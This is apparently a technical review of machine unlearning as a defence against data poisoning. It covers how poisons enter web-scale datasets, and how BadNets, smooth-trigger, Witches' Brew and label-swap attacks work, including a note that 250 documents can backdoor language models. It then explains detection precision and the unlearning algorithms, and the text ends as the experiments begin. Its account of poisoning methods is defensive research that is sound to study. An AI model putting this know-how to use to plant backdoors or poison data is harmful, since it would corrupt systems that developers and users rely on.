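# Removing Poisoned Training Examples by Machine Unlearning: Which Algorithms Succeed and What False Positives Do to Them

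## Data poisoning, unlearning and the errors of detection

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. A model such as an image classifier contains many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on many labelled examples to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the labels. An attacker who controls some of the examples can therefore influence the weights. By altering or adding a few examples, called poisons, the attacker can make the trained model misbehave in a chosen way, such as reading a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign.

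A developer who learns of the attack after training can delete the poisoned examples from the dataset, but this does not change the trained model's weights. Training a new model on the cleaned data would remove their effect, but often takes a lot of compute. Machine unlearning methods use less compute by adjusting the existing model's weights to remove the effect of particular examples. Most of these methods come from work on privacy, where people ask for their own data to be deleted. A developer removing poisons must instead find them, and any detection method will miss some and flag some clean examples by mistake.

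### How poisons get into training data

Large datasets come mostly from the web, and no one inspects each item. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider can exploit this. The first targets image datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the listed domains have since expired, so an attacker can buy them and serve different images from the same addresses under the original captions. Carlini and colleagues calculated that they could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections of captioned images, for 60 US dollars. The second targets datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but the snapshot procedure visits articles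 in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and the edit stays in the snapshot after editors revert it on the site.

Attackers can also use simpler methods. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang gave the example of crowdsourcing workers who deliberately label legitimate emails as spam. In one earlier attack of this kind, making 3% of the labels wrong was enough to noticeably damage a spam filter.

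Data poisoning can work with a small number of examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

### What the main attacks do

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack that is now standard in experiments. The attacker adds a small visible patch to the corner of some training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. At test time, the model gives that label to images that carry this patch, the trigger. On handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of triggered images. Their error on ordinary images was at most 0.17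 percentage points above that of a clean model, so a developer who checks the model on ordinary test data will notice nothing. *BadNets* also poisoned a traffic-sign detector, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector misclassified about 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, and it made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck on.

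Only the patch in a poisoned image predicts the false label, so training lowers the loss by producing weights that detect the patch. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in the digit models that appeared to be dedicated to detecting it.

A detector can also easily find a patch in the corner by looking at the image's frequencies. Any image can be written as a sum of cosine waves, and natural images have most of their energy in the low-frequency waves. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) showed that the triggers then in use, including ones invisible to the eye, left strong traces at high frequencies. They then designed a trigger without such traces. For one image after another, their procedure computes the small change that would push an already trained classifier towards the target class, filters out that change's high frequencies, and adds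 up the results. This produces a faint, smooth pattern over the whole image, known as the frequency trigger or smooth trigger. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. With a tenth of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked 97.25% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 84.54%, against 85.50% for the unpoisoned model. As with BadNets, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images.

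*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that poisons training images without changing their labels. In its example, a security system sorts images of luggage, and the attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe. The attacker can make only slight changes to a small part of the training images, and a human checks all of them and labels them correctly. The attack targets a single image, which has no trigger or other alteration at test time.

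It works by imitation. If the attacker could put the target image $x^t$ into the training set with the wrong label $y^{adv}$, each training step would move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that false pairing. Call the gradient for this pairing $g_{target}$. The attacker cannot insert the pairing, so takes images that really belong to the class $y^{adv}$ and adjusts their pixels until their combined gradient $g_{poison}$, computed with their own correct labels, points the same way. Formally, the attacker minimises

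$$1 - \frac{\langle g_{target},\, g_{poison}\rangle}{\lVert g_{target}\rVert\,\lVert g_{poison}\rVert}$$

while keeping every pixel change below a small bound. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and the expression is zero when they align perfectly. A developer who trains on these images in the ordinary way then also teaches the model, unknowingly, that the target belongs to the wrong class. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, changes to 0.05% of the images were enough to succeed in 80% of trials. Filters that look for unusual training examples did little better than guessing, since the poisons lie among the clean examples and look like them.

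In interclass confusion, the attacker changes only the labels. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) devised it as a test for unlearning in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*. They swapped the labels of equal numbers of examples from two classes, so that the model learned to confuse the two. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) later mislabelled half the cats in CIFAR-10 as dogs and half the dogs as cats. The images contain no added pattern to detect, and the harm extends to the model's predictions on cats and dogs in general. Annotators who misread their guidelines can produce the same data without an attacker.

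Indiscriminate poisoning aims to make the model worse at everything. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which the attacker picks a set of bad weights, then alters the poisons so that the loss on the whole poisoned dataset has zero gradient at those weights and training can settle there. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 81.67% with 750 such poisons and 69.62% with 1,250. Pawelczyk and colleagues also used random Gaussian noise as a poison, adding it to training images and keeping a record of it. The noise hardly changes ordinary accuracy, but it leaves a statistical trace in the model. If the trace remains after unlearning, the deleted examples still have some influence on the model.

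### Unlearning for privacy

The European Union's right to be forgotten entitles people to have their data deleted. For a search engine, this means taking down links. It is less clear what deletion means for a trained model because, as *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) explains, removing someone's records from the dataset does not change the model's parameters unless the developer retrains it. Deep networks also memorise some of their training examples, which cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020) gives as a reason for wanting models that can forget. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) observed that for many standard models, the only way to remove a person's data completely is to retrain from scratch, which is often too costly.

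Cao and Yang named the problem machine unlearning and solved it for models whose learning algorithms use the training data only through a small number of sums. A developer who stores these sums can remove an example by subtracting its contribution and recomputing the model. For one malware detector this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day. The method does not work for deep networks, because each training step depends on the weights produced by all the earlier steps. The algorithms in the following sections are therefore mostly approximate, meaning they adjust the existing weights to try to get close to the model that retraining would have produced. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them from exact unlearning, which retrains but tries to limit how much data that involves.

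The flagged set $F$ contains the training examples that the developer gives the algorithm to remove. Many papers call it the forget set or deletion set. The retained set, $D \setminus F$, is the rest of the training data $D$. In privacy work, an unlearning algorithm succeeds perfectly if no one can tell its models apart from models trained on the retained set alone.

### Why removing poisons is a different task

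Removing poisoned data was one of the original reasons for machine unlearning. Cao and Yang wrote that when attackers pollute the training data of a malware or spam detector, the polluted data has to be forgotten to make the detector secure again. Goel and colleagues (2024) argued that the same set of algorithms does not serve both privacy and the removal of bad data, and called the latter corrective unlearning.

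Their main point is that retraining from scratch on the retained set, the ideal that privacy algorithms try to approximate, may not remove the effect of poisons. When a person asks for deletion, the request defines the flagged set, so no example can be missing from it. Retraining then gives the correct result, and the problem is how much computing time it takes. A developer removing poisons may not know which examples are poisoned. If the developer finds only 300 of 500 poisons, the other 200 stay in the retained set, and a model retrained on that set learns from them again. Retraining can therefore be slow and still reproduce the attack it was meant to remove.

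Unlearning for privacy and unlearning to remove poison also have different aims. Removing a person's genuine data usually lowers a model's accuracy, and privacy research accepts that loss. Some of its algorithms even push the model towards random answers on the flagged examples. After a poisoning attack, the developer wants correct answers, with the stop sign with the sticker classified as a stop sign, so removing the poison should improve the model. Goel and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a thought experiment on two classes. If half of each class carries the other's label, a model does no better than chance on new images, about 50%. Deleting the mislabelled half leaves correct data from which a new model could reach good accuracy. To match that new model, an unlearning algorithm has to learn something as well as erase, because erasing alone would leave accuracy at about 50%.

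Poison removal, however, does not have to keep the attacker's examples confidential, so it does not matter if someone could still work out from the model which poisons it trained on, as long as the model behaves properly. The developer may also study the known poisons to find the rest, though whether this works depends on the attack. Goel and colleagues (2024) point to results in learning theory which suggest that a small sample of well-hidden poisons in high-dimensional data may not be enough. In their experiments, the full set contains 500 poisons, each an image with 3,072 numbers.

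The flagged set can be produced in different ways. Goel and colleagues (2024) assume that a developer carefully inspects a random part of the data and flags the poisons there. The flagged set is then incomplete but contains only poisons, and they leave the complication of clean examples flagged by mistake to later work. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, instead start from a test input that the model gets wrong and trace the error back to the training examples behind it. Their search covers the entire dataset and also flags clean examples.

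### Measuring whether removal worked

Two questions matter after unlearning: whether the attack still works, and whether the model is still good at its job. The usual measure for the attack is the poison success rate, also called attack success rate:

$$\text{poison success rate} = \frac{\text{attacked test inputs assigned to the attacker's class}}{\text{all attacked test inputs}} \times 100\%$$

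For the job there is test accuracy:

$$\text{test accuracy} = \frac{\text{ordinary test inputs classified correctly}}{\text{all ordinary test inputs}} \times 100\%$$

Goel and colleagues (2024) prefer to ask whether the model gives the right answer on attacked inputs. This is corrected accuracy:

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{\text{attacked test inputs assigned to their true class}}{\text{all attacked test inputs}} \times 100\%$$

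With only two classes, a model that stops predicting the attacker's class must predict the true one, so poison success rate and corrected accuracy add up to 100%. With ten classes, they can add up to less. If a model assigns 3% of triggered images to the attacker's class, 60% to the true class and 37% to other classes, the attack has failed, but the model still misclassifies 40% of those images.

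What counts as an attacked input depends on the attack.

| Attack | Attacked test inputs | Sign that the attack still works |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Images with the patch | The model assigns them to the attacker's class |
| Smooth trigger | Images with the faint pattern | The model assigns them to the attacker's class |
| Witches' Brew | One chosen image, unaltered | The model assigns it to the attacker's class |
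| Interclass confusion | All images of the two classes | The model mistakes one class for the other |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | The whole test set | Test accuracy is low |

Witches' Brew targets a single image, so each attack either succeeds or fails, and measuring a success rate requires repeated trials. Geiping and colleagues drew ten cases at random, trained eight new models on each and averaged the results. For interclass confusion, Goel and colleagues (2022) measure targeted error, the share of test images from the two confused classes that the model assigns to the other class of the pair. For indiscriminate poisoning, which targets no particular inputs, test accuracy has to measure both the attack's effect and the model's general performance.

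Studies also define success differently, so an algorithm can do well by one study's standard and poorly by another's. Li and colleagues count an attack as removed when the poison success rate falls below 5%. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare the result with a model retrained without any of the poisons, and limit each algorithm to a tenth of the original training effort. Goel and colleagues (2024) ask what share of the poisons a developer must flag before corrected accuracy approaches that of such a retrained model.

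### Missed poisons and false positives

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A missed poison is a poison that it does not flag, and it stays in the retained set. A false positive is a clean example that it flags, and it ends up in the flagged set among the poisons. Two ratios describe how common these errors are:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{flagged poisons}}{\text{all poisons}} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{flagged poisons}}{\text{all flagged examples}}$$

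Recall, which papers also call the true positive rate, falls with every missed poison. Precision falls with every false positive.

A detector can have high recall and a low false-positive rate but very poor precision. In a common experimental set-up, 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 are poisoned. A detector that catches 95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones would flag 475 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones, so its precision would be about 16%.

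| | Flagged | Retained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Clean images | 2,475 | 47,025 | 49,500 |
| Total | 2,950 | 47,050 | 50,000 |

Precision is 475 out of 2,950, or about 16%. The cause is the imbalance between the two groups: there are 99 clean images for every poison, so a small share of the clean images is still a large number. If $\pi$ is the share of poisons in the data, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of clean examples wrongly flagged, then

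$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only about 53 clean images, roughly one in 940. Precision falls further when there are fewer poisons. Li and colleagues use only 125 in some experiments on CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size, and there the 95%-and-5% detector would have a precision of under 5%. This is a particular concern for large models, because about 250 documents can poison a language model of any size tested. If the number of poisons stays the same while the dataset grows, poisons make up a smaller share of the data and precision drops.

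Tests on heavily poisoned data can make a detector look more precise than it would be in practice. Zeng and colleagues evaluated theirs on data that was half poisoned. On CIFAR-10 images with the BadNets trigger, it caught 90.5% of the poisons, and its overall accuracy of 94.1% implies that it flagged about 2.3% of the clean images. More than 97% of the images it flagged were therefore poisoned. If only 1% of the images had been poisoned, the same two rates would have given a precision of about 28%. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, which used realistic proportions of poison, precision was mostly even lower.

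A stricter threshold reduces false positives but lets more poisons through, and some attacks can still succeed with only a few missed poisons. A developer who fears the attack more than the loss of some clean data will therefore accept many false positives to raise recall. In the worked example, the unlearning algorithm then receives about five clean images for every poison, with no labels showing which are which.

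## How the unlearning algorithms work

Some unlearning algorithms train the model without the flagged examples. Others use those examples to calculate weight changes that move the model away from what it learned from them.

To illustrate the difference, suppose an attacker has poisoned a traffic-sign classifier by putting the same yellow patch on signs of every kind and labelling them all "speed limit". These poisoned images make up 1% of the training data. One image the developer has flagged is a photograph of a stop sign with the patch, which the poisoned model labels "speed limit" with a probability of 99%.

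The update rules need a little notation. Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to class $y$ for the image $x$. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is $-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the image's label. It is close to zero when the model is confident of the label, and it grows without limit as the label's probability approaches zero. For a set of examples $S$, the average loss is

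$$L_S(\theta) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} -\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla L_S(\theta)$ gives, for each weight, the rate at which the average loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training lowers the loss by repeating the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_D(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through $D$ is an epoch. Below, $F$ is the flagged set, $R = D \setminus F$ is the retained set, and $\theta_0$ denotes the poisoned model's weights.

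### Retraining

Retraining discards $\theta_0$, starts from new random weights and runs the original training procedure on $R$. It is also called exact unlearning (EU) or RewoD (retraining without the deletion set).

The new model is trained without the flagged stop sign and learns from the other stop signs that a red octagon means "stop". If $R$ contains no patched images, nothing in the training data connects the patch with speed limits, and the new model will probably classify a patched stop sign by the rest of the image. The developer does not need to know the correct label of any flagged image.

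Retraining needs no settings beyond those of the original training, but it takes as much computation. In the 2024 experiments of Goel and colleagues, it took 49.9 minutes on average. Some exact methods reduce the computation by dividing the data into parts before training and fitting a separate model to each part, so that a deletion affects only some of the models. Goel and colleagues note that these methods become much less efficient as the number of deletions grows. If 500 poisoned examples are spread randomly across 20 parts, practically every part contains some, and the developer has to retrain all 20 models.

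Of the algorithms described here, only retraining guarantees that the flagged examples have no influence on the new weights. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) classifies retraining as exact, and fine-tuning, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD as heuristic. The heuristic algorithms may work well in experiments, but there is no proof that they remove an example's influence.

### Fine-tuning on the retained set

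Fine-tuning keeps the poisoned model and continues to train it on the retained set only:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_R(\theta), \qquad \text{starting from } \theta_0$$

Papers call fine-tuning CF, for catastrophic forgetting, or GD, for gradient descent. Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from earlier examples when they continue training without them. Fine-tuning relies on the network forgetting the poisoned examples in this way.

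The main setting is how long to train. Goel and colleagues used 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the original training on CIFAR-10, and otherwise kept the original procedure. This took 10.5 minutes, about a fifth as long as retraining.

However, the update does not target the patch. The poisoned model usually fits the retained examples well, so their loss is low and its gradient is small. If none of them contains the patch, their loss also does not depend on how the model responds to it. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation, in which poisons move the weights at right angles to the directions in which clean examples move them, so further steps on clean examples cannot reverse the change. In a linear regression, they found that the steps on clean data were nearly perpendicular to the change that would have removed the poisons' effect. A linear regression is far simpler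 than a deep network, so this result illustrates the mechanism but does not show how much it matters in an image classifier.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also test noisy gradient descent (NGD), which adds random Gaussian noise to each fine-tuning step. The noise moves the weights in all directions, including those in which fine-tuning on the clean data alone would not move them.

A cheaper option is to change only part of the network. An image passes through the network's layers in order. Early layers typically respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour, and the last layers combine these responses into a class. Goel and colleagues introduced two algorithms in 2022 that use this structure:

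- CFk freezes all but the last $k$ layers and fine-tunes those on $R$.
- EUk also freezes all but the last $k$ layers, but resets those to new starting values and trains them on $R$ from there.

Some papers define $k$ differently. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, by Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, uses it for the number of frozen layers at the start of the network. In that paper's experiments, both algorithms changed only the last block of layers.

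Both algorithms leave any patch detector in the early layers intact, such as the dedicated first-layer filters that Gu and colleagues found in their BadNets models. CFk starts training the last layers from their poisoned values, which already connect the patch to "speed limit". EUk removes this connection, and clean data does not train its new layers to form it again. However, EUk has more to relearn. Kurmanji and colleagues trained its new layers with the same settings as a full retraining, whereas CFk needed only the settings for fine-tuning. Each step of either algorithm takes less computation than a step of full training, because neither calculates gradients for the frozen layers.

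### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the training step and applies it to the flagged set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L_F(\theta), \qquad \text{starting from } \theta_0$$

Each step of plain gradient ascent raises the loss on the flagged examples. Because the algorithm does not use the retained set, an epoch of ascent on 500 flagged images out of 50,000 takes about 1% of the compute of an epoch of training.

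Gradient ascent tries to undo the steps that taught the model the poisons, but it can do so only roughly because it starts from different weights than those steps did. One could instead store every update during training and later subtract the ones that involved flagged examples. Kurmanji and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of storage and that the result can still be far from a retrained model.

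To see what ascent does to the stop sign, consider the scores that the network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. If $z_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $y$ is the image's label, the derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_c}\bigl(-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr) = \begin{cases} p_\theta(c \mid x) - 1 & \text{if } c = y \\ p_\theta(c \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

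Gradient ascent lowers the score for "speed limit" in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for "speed limit". It raises every other class's score in proportion to that class's own probability.

Gradient ascent takes larger steps as it proceeds, whereas the steps in ordinary training shrink as the model fits the labels. When the model assigns a label a probability of 99%, the push to lower that probability has a strength of only 0.01. The strength rises to 0.5 at a probability of 50% and to almost 1 near zero. The loss has no maximum at which ascent would stop, so the developer has to end the process before it ruins the model. This makes the learning rate and the number of steps the critical settings.

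Ascent also doesn't specify which class is correct. It shifts the model's prediction for the stop sign away from "speed limit" and towards whichever other classes the model already gives the highest probability. This may well be "stop", since the image shows a red octagon, but the update contains no information that "stop" is correct. The problem disappears when there are only two classes.

Finally, ascent changes all the weights the model used to assign this image its label, not just those that respond to the patch. Some of these weights also help the model recognise real speed-limit signs. Since the algorithm does not train on the retained set, nothing corrects this damage.

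### NegGrad+

NegGrad+ combines ascent on the flagged set with fine-tuning on the retained set. It minimises

$$\beta\, L_R(\theta) - (1-\beta)\, L_F(\theta), \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is fine-tuning, and at $\beta = 0$ it is gradient ascent, which some papers call NegGrad. For values between 0 and 1, each step lowers the loss on retained examples while raising it on flagged ones. If ascent on the stop sign makes the model worse at recognizing real speed-limit signs, the loss on those signs rises, and the first term adjusts the weights to lower it again.

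The main setting is $\beta$, and useful values lie very close to 1. Kurmanji and colleagues used 0.95 in small experiments and 0.9999 in larger ones, and found that low values quickly made training diverge. This is to be expected, because the loss on the retained set cannot fall below zero, while the algorithm can always improve the objective by raising the loss on the flagged set further.

Both terms are averages, so each flagged image has more weight when the flagged set is small. Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 of 40,000 training images in one of their larger experiments. With $\beta = 0.9999$, each flagged image had about one twenty-fifth of the weight of a retained image, whereas $\beta = 0.95$ would have given it about 21 times the weight.

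NegGrad+ requires slightly more compute than fine-tuning for the same number of epochs because it processes the flagged set as well as the retained set. The larger experiments used five epochs.

### SCRUB

SCRUB (SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound), which Kurmanji and colleagues proposed, also pushes in opposite directions on the two sets, but it compares the model with its former self. It uses two copies of the poisoned model. One copy, called the teacher, keeps the weights $\theta_0$. The other, the student, starts from the same weights and changes. The distance between their outputs on an image is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

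$$d(x;\theta) = \sum_c p_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)}{p_\theta(c \mid x)}$$

It is zero when student and teacher give every class the same probability. SCRUB minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} d(x;\theta) \;+\; \gamma\, L_R(\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F} d(x;\theta)$$

Two of the terms protect the model's performance on the retained set. The $\alpha$ term keeps the student's outputs close to the teacher's, including the small probabilities the teacher gives to other classes. The $\gamma$ term is the ordinary training loss on the labels. The last term has a minus sign, so minimising the whole expression pushes the student's outputs on flagged images away from the teacher's.

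When the model has learned a poison well, the last term has almost the same effect as gradient ascent. The teacher assigns a 99% probability to "speed limit" for the stop sign, so nearly all of the sum $d$ comes from that class, and $d$ is close to $-\ln p_\theta(\text{speed limit} \mid x)$, the ordinary loss on the attacker's label. Goel and colleagues can therefore describe SCRUB's forgetting step both as moving away from the original model and as gradient ascent.

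When Kurmanji and colleagues optimised all three terms at once, the loss oscillated, because the terms pull the weights in different directions. SCRUB therefore alternates:

1. It runs an epoch on the flagged set that increases $d$.
2. It runs an epoch on the retained set that decreases the two protective terms.
3. It repeats both a few times, then usually adds further epochs on the retained set alone to repair remaining damage.

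A repair epoch is much longer than a forgetting epoch. In the experiment with 100 flagged images, Kurmanji and colleagues used batches of 16 flagged images for forgetting and 64 retained images for repair. One forgetting epoch took 7 steps, and one repair epoch took more than 600.

The developer has to choose the number of epochs of each kind, the batch sizes, the learning rate, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Kurmanji and colleagues lowered the learning rate during unlearning, which they considered crucial for controlling the oscillations. Goel and colleagues also had to lower it to keep training stable. They ran SCRUB for 1,000 steps, with forgetting only in the first 200, and tried eight values of $\alpha$. A run took 16.9 minutes, about a third as long as retraining.

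A variant called SCRUB+R saves the model after every epoch, then keeps the version whose error on the flagged set is closest to its error on similar images not used in training. This choice matters for privacy but not for removing poisons. An unusually high error on someone's data would reveal that the developer had deleted it.

### BadT

BadT, short for Bad Teacher, uses two teachers. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, take the poisoned model as the teacher for retained images and a network with random weights as the teacher for flagged ones. The student again starts as a copy of the poisoned model. If $p_{\text{rand}}$ stands for the outputs of the random network, and $u$ is 1 for a flagged image and 0 for a retained one, the loss on an image is

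$$(1-u)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta\bigr) + u\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{rand}}\,\|\,p_\theta\bigr)$$

A random network has learned nothing, so with ten classes it gives each a probability of roughly 10%. The student learns to give similarly even probabilities for the flagged images. Chundawat and colleagues found that a program producing equal probabilities with a little noise could replace the random network without much loss of performance.

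Unlike gradient ascent, BadT has a definite end point, because the divergence from the random network is zero once the student's outputs match that network's. This makes the process easier to control. But the end point is designed for privacy, so the ideal result for BadT on the patched stop sign is an uninformative prediction rather than the correct label.

Chundawat and colleagues trained the student for one epoch on the flagged set and 30% of the retained set, and reported that this was about 70 times faster than retraining. Kurmanji and colleagues instead used the entire retained set, because using 30% led to high test error. Goel and colleagues ran BadT for 1,000 steps, which took 33.2 minutes. That was two-thirds as long as retraining and longer than any other approximate algorithm took in their comparison.

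*RULER* (2026) tests a version with only the random teacher. This version trains on the true labels for the retained set instead of the original model's outputs.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more to the flagged examples than to the training data as a whole. It does no training. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, based it on the finding that large networks memorise particular training examples. They reasoned that some weights must be specialised for this, and that removing them would do little harm to what the model has learned in general.

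To measure how much the $i$-th weight matters to a set of examples $S$, SSD uses

$$I_{S,i} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\left(\frac{\partial \ln p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}$$

The derivative measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the log-probability of the example's label. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count alike. These values form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how sensitive a model's outputs are to its weights. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or 121 trillion entries for a network with 11 million weights, so SSD uses only the diagonal.

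The simplest way to use this measure would be to set every weight with $I_{F,i} > 0$ to zero. But almost every weight matters at least slightly to the flagged set, so this would destroy the model. SSD instead compares each weight's importance for the flagged set with its importance for all the training data, and changes the weight only if the ratio exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in SCRUB):

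$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min\!\left(\lambda\,\dfrac{I_{D,i}}{I_{F,i}},\; 1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } I_{F,i} > \alpha\, I_{D,i} \\[2ex] \theta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The dampening factor in front of $\theta_i$ is smaller for more specialised weights, and the constant $\lambda$ controls how strong the dampening is. Capping the factor at 1 ensures that SSD never enlarges a weight.

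Foster and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$ for most of their experiments on small images. With these settings, SSD leaves a weight unchanged if it is 8 times as important to the flagged set as to the whole dataset, multiplies it by 0.08 if it is 12.5 times as important, and multiplies it by 0.01 if it is 100 times as important. Every weight above the threshold therefore loses at least 90% of its size. The change is more gradual if $\lambda$ equals $\alpha$, because the dampening factor is then close to 1 for weights just above the threshold.

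In the traffic-sign model, the flagged images show signs of every kind, so the weights that detect red octagons matter not much more to the flagged set than to the rest of the data, and SSD does not change them. The weights that connect the patch to "speed limit" matter to every flagged image and to hardly any clean one. Since poisons are 1% of the data, these weights are about 100 times as important for the flagged set as for the whole dataset on average, and SSD reduces them to 1% of their size. Other weights help produce the answer "speed limit" for both patched signs and real speed-limit signs. The ratio of their importance for the flagged set to their importance for the whole dataset is lower, and the threshold determines whether SSD shrinks them too.

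If this works, the patch no longer has much effect on the scores, and the octagon determines the answer. The model can then classify the patched stop sign correctly, even though SSD never used the label "stop". Retraining can reach the same result because the new model never learns to connect the patch with "speed limit". Gradient ascent makes "speed limit" less likely for this image through whichever weight changes do so fastest.

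The calculation hardly depends on how many of the poisons the developer has flagged. Missed poisons are included in the average over the whole dataset, but *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) points out that they are too few to influence it much. Schoepf and colleagues also developed XLF, a variant of SSD that measures importance differently, and an automatic search for the threshold.

SSD is fast because it needs only one pass through the data to compute gradients. It took Goel and colleagues 1.8 minutes, less than 4% of the time retraining took. Most of that time goes to computing importance values for the whole dataset. A developer can compute these once after training, store them and use them for every later removal, even without keeping the dataset.

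Finding good settings takes work. Foster and colleagues changed the settings to $\alpha = 50$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ for a dataset of faces, where the classes are more alike. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each result, with values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1,000,000. SSD has no step that repairs damage to the model, so Foster and colleagues expect accuracy to decline eventually if a developer applies SSD repeatedly.

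### Leaving out and pushing against

Retraining, CF, CFk and EUk train only on the unflagged examples, so flagging an image affects the result only by removing it from the data. Gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB, BadT and SSD use the flagged examples to counteract what the model learned from them. The first four train the model to give different outputs on those images. SSD does no training, but it uses gradients from the flagged images to choose which weights to shrink.

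Algorithms that train the model against flagged examples need a detector with fewer false positives than algorithms that only leave those examples out. If the detector flags a clean image of a stop sign by mistake, leaving it out loses one correct image among thousands, but training against it steers the model away from the correct label.

Pushing also requires the developer to choose how hard to push, because too weak a push leaves the attack in place and too strong a push makes the model less accurate. Goel and colleagues found this choice surprisingly difficult. The settings with the best accuracy on ordinary images may leave the attack in place, since attacked images are a small part of what the model sees. Corrected accuracy would be a better guide, but it requires the correct labels of the flagged images, which the developer often does not know. Goel and colleagues therefore scored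 each setting by averaging the model's accuracy on ordinary held-out images with the share of flagged images whose predicted class had changed.

| Algorithm | Leaves out or pushes against? | What it does with the flagged set | What it does with the retained set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Leaves out | Nothing | Trains a new model on it |
| CF | Leaves out | Nothing | Continues training all layers on it |
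| CFk | Leaves out | Nothing | Continues training the last $k$ layers on it |
| EUk | Leaves out | Nothing | Resets the last $k$ layers and trains them on it |
| Gradient ascent | Pushes against | Raises the loss on its labels | Nothing |
| NegGrad+ | Pushes against | Raises the loss on its labels | Lowers the loss on its labels in the same step |
| SCRUB | Pushes against | Moves outputs away from the poisoned model's | Keeps outputs close to the poisoned model's and to the labels, in separate epochs |
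| BadT | Pushes against | Moves outputs towards a random network's | Keeps outputs close to the poisoned model's |
| SSD | Pushes against | Finds the weights that matter most to it and shrinks them | Uses it, together with the flagged set, to measure how much each weight matters overall |

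## Experiments with every poison flagged

The simplest way to test an unlearning algorithm is to give it a flagged set that contains every poison and no clean examples, so precision and recall are both 100%. The retained set is then free of poison. If the attack survives, detection errors cannot be the cause.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran such a test with an unusually varied set of attacks. They compared eight algorithms: fine-tuning on the retained set, noisy gradient descent, CFk, EUk, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to classify film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative.

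Each algorithm could use up to a tenth of the original training compute, which meant ten epochs for ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. A limit is necessary because a developer who has enough compute to repeat the full training can retrain without the poisons.

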